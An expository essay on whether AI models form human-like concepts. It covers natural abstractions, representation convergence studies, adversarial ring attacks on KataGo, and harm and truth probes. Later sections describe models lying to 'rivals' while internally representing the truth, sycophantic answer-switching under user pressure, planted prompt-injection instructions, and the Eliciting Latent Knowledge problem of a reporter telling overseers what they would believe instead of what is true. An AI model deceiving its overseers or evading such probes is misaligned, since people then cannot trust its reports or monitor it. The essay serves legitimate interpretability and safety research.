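Many concepts fit any finite set of examples, but learners don't choose among them at random. If the world makes some concepts much more useful than others, people and models that learn about the same world should end up with many of the same ones. Researchers have tried to prove when this must happen, and have measured how closely models' concepts match each other's and people's. They have found a good deal of agreement, mostly on broad categories of familiar things.

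### Natural abstractions

A *natural abstraction* is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that most human concepts are probably natural abstractions, and that even a very powerful AI system could therefore represent them faithfully.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts. It is weaker evidence that models share them too, because babies and adults may have the same concepts only because they have the same kind of brain.

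Wentworth and Lorell then work out when one learner can be sure of expressing a concept in another learner's terms. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a *latent*, something a learner infers instead of observing. Alice's latent *L* is *natural* if it meets two conditions. It must mediate between the two parts, which means that once we know *L*, seeing one part tells us nothing more about the other:

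*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *L*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *L*)

It must also be redundant, which means that we can work it out from either part alone:

*L* = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂)

For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two separate portions of the gas in a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. We can find the temperature by measuring either portion, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, the exact movements of the molecules in one portion give us almost no information about those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

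If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that also mediates. Bob's latent has to capture everything the two portions have in common. Either portion reveals the temperature, so Bob's latent must contain it in some form. Bob's concept might be very strange, such as a list of the position and speed of every molecule in one portion, but Alice could still calculate the temperature from it.

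Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her latent from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results will almost always match unless the coin is within about three percentage points of fair. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

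The theorem doesn't rule out a partial match, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, while a model with a partial match goes wrong on cases where its predictions differ from ours. Many concepts may not be natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words name one. Temperature is a convenient example, but nobody has shown that "harm" is a natural latent. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that Bob ever uses Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system with limited capacity to tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that connect the two parts, but they haven't proved this.

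### Electrons, actions and effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, expects much less overlap. He wrote that the contents of the early language model GPT-3 were probably "incredibly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth took this to mean that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction. Yudkowsky replied with a less absolute prediction.

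He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because they are useful to anything that predicts the natural world well. He expects less overlap between AI and human concepts of actions and of what one can do with things. One reader added that an AI system's sensors and means of acting would be very different from ours.

Yudkowsky expects the least overlap for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on who is trying to understand it, and people notice how much effort it takes them. An AI system may have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, with no general category of easy ones. He allows that this concept might be general enough for an AI system to have something similar.

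He considers human values heavily reflective, so on this view a model's concepts would differ most from ours where developers most need them to match. Another reader objected that an AI system needs a concept of what people value to predict them well, because their behaviour depends on their values. That seems right, but the same reader pointed out that a system could have this concept without its own goals relating to it in a way we would like.

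Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10% to 20% chance of being basically right about natural abstraction, and thinks disaster would be almost certain if natural abstraction failed completely. Neither tested his prediction in this exchange.

### Do models converge with each other?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world as they improve. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and a sentence are like two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns from enough of either might learn to represent the events behind them.

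Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because each new task rules out some representations, leaving few that work well for many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. But a preference for simplicity can favour a wrong concept, such as the faulty rule for primes that checks divisors only up to 31.

For an idealised world, they make the argument exact. They consider networks that learn which things tend to occur together. Such a network will represent two things, *a* and *b*, as similar to this degree, apart from a constant:

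similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a* and *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

This is zero if *a* and *b* occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. If pictures and sentences both recorded everything about every event, these frequencies would be the same in both, and so would the similarities. Colour comes fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues found that how often colours occur together in images gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as text does, and both resemble human perception. But they accept that a sentence can't fully convey what a total solar eclipse looks like, and that a photograph can't express a belief in freedom of speech.

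To measure convergence in real models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists, averaged over all the pictures. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise, or poor agreement.

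### The retests of 2026

A larger model can score higher on similarity to another model without having more in common with it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons. On some measures, representations with more values look more similar by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and a model with more layers has more chances of a good match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no longer went with their pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. For measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, most of the convergence disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched across models.

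Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, similarity still rose with size. They conclude that we don't yet know whether the whole arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the results from different measures don't necessarily conflict.

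A test with only 1,024 pictures may also be too easy. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score for one pair of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the models had 15 million items to choose from. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars near it, and both models will find them. In a huge one, the vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

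When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. So these models agree about broad categories and much less about fine detail. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in agreement on the nearest ten to those items being much closer together in a larger collection. But the models still agree less about detail, because detail requires telling very similar items apart.

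Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among the most recent ones, better results on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with greater similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. In their November 2026 retest of 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics was not significantly related to similarity. The highest similarity scores with good captions were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

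These scores are correlations, and don't show that models use what they share. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer to showing this. For each word, the researchers found the pattern of activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The patterns in language and vision models mostly matched after a single overall rotation. When the researchers rotated a word's pattern from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both text and images, that model named a different object there. (It had learned from text too, so this is not evidence about a purely visual learner.)

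Even if models converged completely, we would not know what they had converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that they might share accidental correlations rather than a picture of reality. They might also share human habits, since people decide what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, developers often try to make AI systems that reason as people do. This would bring models closer to us, but we could not count on that similarity in cases where people have left no record.

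### Testing models against people

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision models and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Other studies have compared models with people directly.

Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models trained only to predict text. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after seeing one example, and about 89% after 24. The researchers then used the model's internal activity to calculate how similarly it represented different concepts. These similarities correlated with people's ratings of word pairs at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

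The activity also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as how fast animals are. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales and weakest for the age of clothing. So a model can learn a great deal of human concept structure from text alone.

The model did less well when people had judged pictures. In an odd-one-out test, people look at three objects and choose the one that fits least with the others. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and differences between people limit any prediction to about 68%. Most of the model's errors came when people had relied on colour or texture.

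Vision models can group things differently from people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that asked people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three images. Given a birthday cake, a tapir and a sheep, both people and models picked the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most vision models chose the cat because they relied more on surface features such as texture and background colour.

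The DeepMind team tried to correct this with human judgments. They had millions of judgments, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model safely. So they used them to train a small addition to an existing model, then used the combined model to produce millions of human-like judgments about a million other pictures. Models trained on the new judgments agreed with people much more often. They also got better at learning a category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image. This is some support for natural abstraction, since human-like categories were useful for more than imitating people, although ordinary training had not produced those categories.

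### Senses, movement and feeling

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys with more than 4,000 participants in total. Some questions had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others asked how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body.

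The study compared each model with individual people, using the similarity between one person and another as the baseline. The table gives the number of questions on which the study found no evidence that a model's similarity to people fell below that baseline.

| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement (7 questions) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
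| Senses (6 questions) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 questions) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four models, all now old, those trained on images as well as text were closer to people on questions related to vision.

Yudkowsky's prediction is about the categories that an AI system uses for its own purposes, whereas the paper's example instructions were about how exciting "human beings think each word is". The answers therefore show what the models have learned about people, and a system could predict our feelings accurately without sorting anything by them itself. For this reason, the weak results for movement don't necessarily confirm his prediction about concepts tied to action, and the strong results for excitement don't necessarily contradict his prediction about reflective concepts.

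*The Grounding Gap* illustrates how much the measured agreement between models and people depends on the way researchers ask. In one of its experiments, 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, named four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily properties, feelings and internal states, social properties, and word associations. The best model's results correlated with people's at 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Compared with people, the models gave many more word associations and mentioned feelings far less often.

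The same models did much better when the question named the property. They rated how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 properties, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people. Larger models did better on this task, but not reliably better when listing properties freely. So the models encode much of what people associate with these words, but don't use it as people do unless the question names the property.

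### Categories and typical examples

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by how similarly each model represented them, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55.

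BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Methods that predate modern language models came close to current ones, so broad categories seem easy to learn from how people use words. The models did much worse on typicality. Most had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical each item is.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by how people and models trade off brevity against detail. They give any way of grouping items a cost:

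cost = complexity + *β* × spread

Complexity is how much information an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight items are split into two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, so the complexity is 1 bit. It is 0 bits if all eight are in one group and 3 bits if each has its own. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and *β* sets how much spread matters.

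The models' groups scored better on the formula than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them think flexibly. But the comparison probably favours the models, because the formula measures spread by distances within a model's own representations, and the method that formed the models' groups is designed to produce groups with little spread. Human categories could score equally well only if they happened to fit the model's arrangement. The result therefore adds to the evidence that people and models arrange items differently, but it is weak evidence about why.

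### What a similarity score leaves out

These scores are all averages over cases that researchers chose, nearly all of them familiar words, objects and pictures. An average can hide errors that are concentrated in one place. The faulty rule for primes is right about 99.5% of the numbers from 32 to 2,000, but all its mistakes are above 1,368.

A low score doesn't prove that a model gets cases wrong, either. A model that represents robins and ostriches as equally typical birds still classifies both as birds.

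Two models can have very similar internal activity and still give different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, using 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Pairs of models were more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). On average, 14 models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics.

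Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of what this measure detects must come from how the networks are built. Gröger and colleagues found that scores on this measure, among others, rise with model size.

Agreement among models doesn't show that they agree with people. In *The Grounding Gap*, models from different companies listed properties freely, and their results were much closer to each other's than to people's. The researchers infer that the models share a way of understanding abstract words that differs from ours. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, which could lead them to agree with each other even where they differ from people.

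### How much do people agree?

People's concepts also differ from one another. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about American politicians. Each person compared one animal or politician with 36 pairs of others, and answered every question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so carelessness does not explain most of the variation between people.

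Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method to group people whose answers followed the same pattern. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Participants expected more people to agree with them than actually did.

The paper also reports average agreement between people of 50%, and 33% for one concept. These figures apparently measure something stricter than how often two people give the same answer, because that rate can't average far below half when a question has only two possible answers. The estimate of the number of variants is better evidence.

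The figures above 0.9 in *The Grounding Gap* come from comparing group averages, and averaging removes most individual differences. A model could therefore be as close to the average as a typical person is and still fall well short of 0.97. Qihui Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with individuals, which is one reason GPT-4 does so well in their results.

People communicate despite these differences, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will usually still agree that it is a bird. But in a classic study that Marti and colleagues discuss, the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and disagree more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. For some unusual shapes, people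 give no single answer for a model to match, so a model's answer differs from theirs only if it falls outside the range they give.

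## Which model concepts part from human ones outside familiar cases?

There may be no fact that settles whether an oddly shaped vessel is a cup or a bowl. In the board game Go, however, the rules determine whether a stone stays on the board. Go also provides one of the clearest examples of a machine that judges ordinary positions at least as well as people do but gets some unusual ones badly wrong.

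### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so much of the skill lies in judging which groups are safe. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead.

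Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This opponent loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

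People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from records of the games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

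### Attempts to repair KataGo

An earlier opponent had won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon, and one hand-written rule stopped that completely. The weakness involving rings was harder to fix. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained rings. By the following May, the original ring-capturing opponent lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. After the researchers trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

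In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. For each one, they trained a new opponent and let the repaired program examine 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|
| More practice from positions with rings, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an opponent learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend | 42% |
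| A new program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Attacks took more compute after the repairs, and KataGo needed little training to resist any one known attack. But slightly different rings still defeated it, although people handle all of them easily. KataGo seems to have learned about rings one kind at a time, like the learner that adds one more prime to its list of divisors after each mistake. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally take one back.

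### Three explanations for a failure

A failure on unfamiliar cases doesn't by itself show that a model has a different concept. If the evidence comes from a probe, the probe may have caught a *correlate*, meaning something that accompanied the concept in the probe's training examples. Or the model may have the human concept and misapply it, as a person does who slips in a long sum. These explanations predict different things:

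| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The probe caught a correlate | The model behaves correctly where the probe is wrong, and a probe trained on better examples gets those cases right |
| The model misapplies the human concept | The errors follow no clear rule, become rarer when the model has more time, and the model recognises them afterwards |
| The model's concept differs | The errors fall where one particular wrong rule would put them, persist when the model has more time, and recur when someone asks again |

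KataGo lost its games through its own moves, so a faulty probe can't explain the losses. Misapplication explains part of the result, since KataGo loses less often when it searches more. But it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. The errors also cluster on rings, and programs from other teams make them too. This looks like a partial match, in which KataGo's concept of a safe group agrees with the human one except on rings.

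Nobody has yet identified the rule that KataGo follows. Its developer suggested that the network judges groups by a local method that doesn't extend to larger ones, and that the type of network was responsible. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had the same weakness, which is evidence against the second suggestion. Tony Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed only in a single stone, which determined whether a ring was complete. The activity was similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26, and training with rings had changed those same parts. They therefore know roughly where in the network the problem arises, but they can't state the rule the way Shintani could for the network that used the hundreds digit to signal a carry.

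Strong Go programs have missed other simple ideas besides rings. Beginners learn about ladders, zigzag chases that often end in a capture, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that the program ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. KataGo's developers gave their network a map of the stones that a ladder could capture, instead of relying on it to discover ladders itself.

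### Chess concepts in deeper layers

The evidence from chess is harder to interpret because it comes from probes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-weight network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They took one of their probing methods from a study of concepts that people could learn from the chess program AlphaZero.

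In the early layers, the best probes detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

A more ordinary explanation is that the layers do different jobs. The early layers stay close to the raw position of the pieces, so a probe there may be computing whether a knight has an outpost rather than reading it from the network. The final layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the outpost to choose one, it may no longer need to represent the outpost in a form that a simple probe can read. A human player who has decided on a move may not be thinking about the reasons for it either.

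Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each idea. Probes trained on ordinary chess were 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, with an average drop of about 8. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 10% to 20%. Accuracy fell most on knight outposts, from 79.6% to 67.9% with one method.

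The network also plays much worse at Chess960, closer to amateur level. Its concept of an outpost may work only in familiar positions, or the concept may be right and the network may play worse because it can't use memorised openings. Researchers could test this by altering the activity that seems to encode an outpost, as Kenneth Li's team did with squares on the Othello board. If the network's moves then changed sensibly in ordinary chess but wrongly in Chess960, that would be evidence that its concept differs from the human one. For now, the drop in the probes' accuracy could just as easily be due to a fault in the probes.

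### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Language models can state definitions as well as apply them, so researchers can also test whether the two agree. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that form with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

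The 32 concepts tested came from literature, game theory and the psychology of biased thinking. Even after defining a concept correctly, the seven models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. A longer test was not much more reliable, because models that had also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further ones.

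No probe was needed here, so either the model misapplied the right concept or it has a wrong one. The rhyming failure looks like misapplication, since GPT-4o could tell that its own answer was wrong. The failure may also have more to do with the sounds of words than with the idea of a rhyme scheme. In another example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people, where one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but later marked this answer wrong. Even someone who knows what a cousin is can easily miscount generations.

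To test whether the models had stable misconceptions, the researchers asked each one to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, so neither seems to have had one stable rule, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, but still failed 52% of the editing tasks after giving correct definitions. Those results would fit a model with stable wrong concepts, but they are only suggestive, because a model may produce easy examples and judge them consistently while misapplying the concept in harder cases.

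A human comparison group would also help. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't measure how often people make them. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of the money or time already spent on it) and still disagree with an expert about whether a particular Reddit story illustrates it.

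### Ordinary words in reasoning text

Training by reward can also change how a model uses ordinary words. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers, produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the comments on the LessWrong essay *the unintelligibility is ours*, one reader cites a finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in this text as on the web. Some commenters think that word meanings will drift whenever training rewards only the final answer, unless developers prevent it. Others reply that models from other companies, including some more capable than o3, write much more readable reasoning, and they suspect that something peculiar to o3's training is the cause. The two main participants agree that the repetitive strings probably serve no useful purpose, and one of them attributes the strings to later safety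 training. Odd vocabulary is weak evidence of odd concepts, because a strange word may be filler or a new label for a familiar idea. Researchers could test whether a word matters by deleting or replacing it and checking whether the model's answers change. If it did matter, they would still have to compare the cases in which the model uses it with the cases covered by any human concept.

### Does a harm probe detect harm?

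Developers would like to use probes to detect harmful requests, so researchers have tested these probes on many kinds of wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Cheng Wang, Zeming Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models with 4 billion to 72 billion weights to distinguish a collection of harmful requests from a collection of harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, labelling almost every harmful request in the new collection as harmless. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so this probe must have learned some difference between the two original collections that had little to do with harm.

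Phrasing explained part of the difference. The researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the requests, the probes got between 83% and 100% right. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On the original collections, a simple program that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes.

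These probes had clearly detected correlates of harm. We can infer little from this about the models' own concept of harm, because the experiments didn't test whether the models themselves mistook bread for a bomb.

A probe trained on better examples should do better if the model represents harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used 450 requests designed so that the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless ones. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On types of request absent from their training, the probes beat a program given only the words by 0.15 to 0.20, so they relied on more than vocabulary. On a separate collection, their lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of requests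 that sounded harmful but weren't.

Tsatsos infers that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. But the requests the probes wrongly flagged come from a collection that tests whether models refuse too much. If a model treats a harmless request as harmful, a probe that flags the request may be detecting the model's concept correctly. Comparing the probe's errors with the model's refusals, request by request, could test this, but Tsatsos didn't measure refusals.

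The same experiments show that a model can keep a concept even when its encoding of that concept changes. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model and then applied it to two models that developers had made by training the base model further. The direction in the internal activity that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes still worked about as well as they had on the base model.

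*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) separates form from harm more directly. It studies instructions that an attacker plants in text a model reads during a task. One direction in the activity of Qwen3-8B seemed to detect these attacks, but it also flagged 98% of planted instructions with harmless goals. It never flagged a long harmless story, so it mainly detected inserted instructions. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and varied only the goal, they could still separate harmful from harmless goals, with an average score of 0.97, or 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects. The model evidently encodes something about harm that the original test did not separate from the form of the instruction.

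### Does a truth probe detect truth?

Truth probes have had similar problems. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises the early work. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activity for true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that a linear boundary separates the two, and Burns and colleagues found a method that needs no labelled examples. Later studies tested whether the probes work on other kinds of statement.

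Negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time. A probe would do this if it detected whether two things go together, as Paris and France do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the negated ones, so the model does represent the truth of both kinds of sentence. The best explanation for the early failure is therefore that the early probes detected a correlate of truth.

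Studies conflict on whether probes for truth work on new topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, and that the directions that separate true from false are often unrelated across tasks. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts generally did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

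In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) think that a model can have both general and specialised directions for truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical conduct) worked well on the other four. The probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on two further tests, which is little better than guessing.

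In one of these tests, the model answered a science question, then was given the same question by a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This assumes that the model still represented its original answer as true. If the claim of expertise had changed what the model represented as true, a truth probe that detected no lie would be correct.

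The prompt in the other test instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect false statements. Probes trained on this material scored only 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests they had partly learned to detect whether a statement met the user's expectations.

A probe trained on all the material did well on everything, so the earlier failures don't show that Llama lacks a general representation of truth. Llama may not use it to answer questions, though. Increasing activity along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while increasing it along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers. The general direction is therefore a doubtful candidate for the model's concept of truth under Chalmers's test of use.

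A probe can also provide evidence that a model is misapplying a concept. *Not One Belief* mentions a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the correct answer while giving a wrong one. The wrong answer is then a poor guide to what the model represents.

### The honest reporter

In all these studies, researchers could check the probes because people knew the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered what happens when people don't. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners see nothing wrong, but the system predicts events in the vault in great detail, so it may encode that the diamond is gone.

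The owners therefore train a *reporter*, an additional network that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, what is true and what a careful human observer would believe are the same. Two quite different reporters would therefore get every training question right:

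- An honest reporter translates what the system encodes about the diamond into an answer.
- A reporter that imitates people works out what a human observer would believe, and says that.

After the theft, the honest reporter would answer that the diamond is gone, and the imitator would answer that it is still there. The imitator's concept only partly matches the owners', because the imitator uses "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "people would think the diamond is in the vault".

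The owners could add examples in which people fell for a trick and discovered it later. That would rule out an imitator of naive observers, but not one that imitates observers who know about those tricks. A bias towards simple rules might not help either. If the system's concepts are very unlike ours, an honest translation could be complicated. But a system that already predicts people well has most of what it needs to work out what they would believe. The problem is easier if "diamond" is a natural abstraction that both the system and its owners use.

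*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates a small version of this ambiguity with a game. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructs it to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

Reward training had taught one model, Gemma 2 9B, to give every rival the wrong value. A probe trained on the model's internal activity in conversations with allies had an AUC of only 0.006 on its activity in conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the model still represented the truth when it lied. The first probe had behaved as though it tracked the answer the model was trained to give.

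The ambiguity doesn't always reverse the probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value whatever the secret was, and probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. In every case the training examples were consistent with two readings of the probe, and which one described it better depended on the model.

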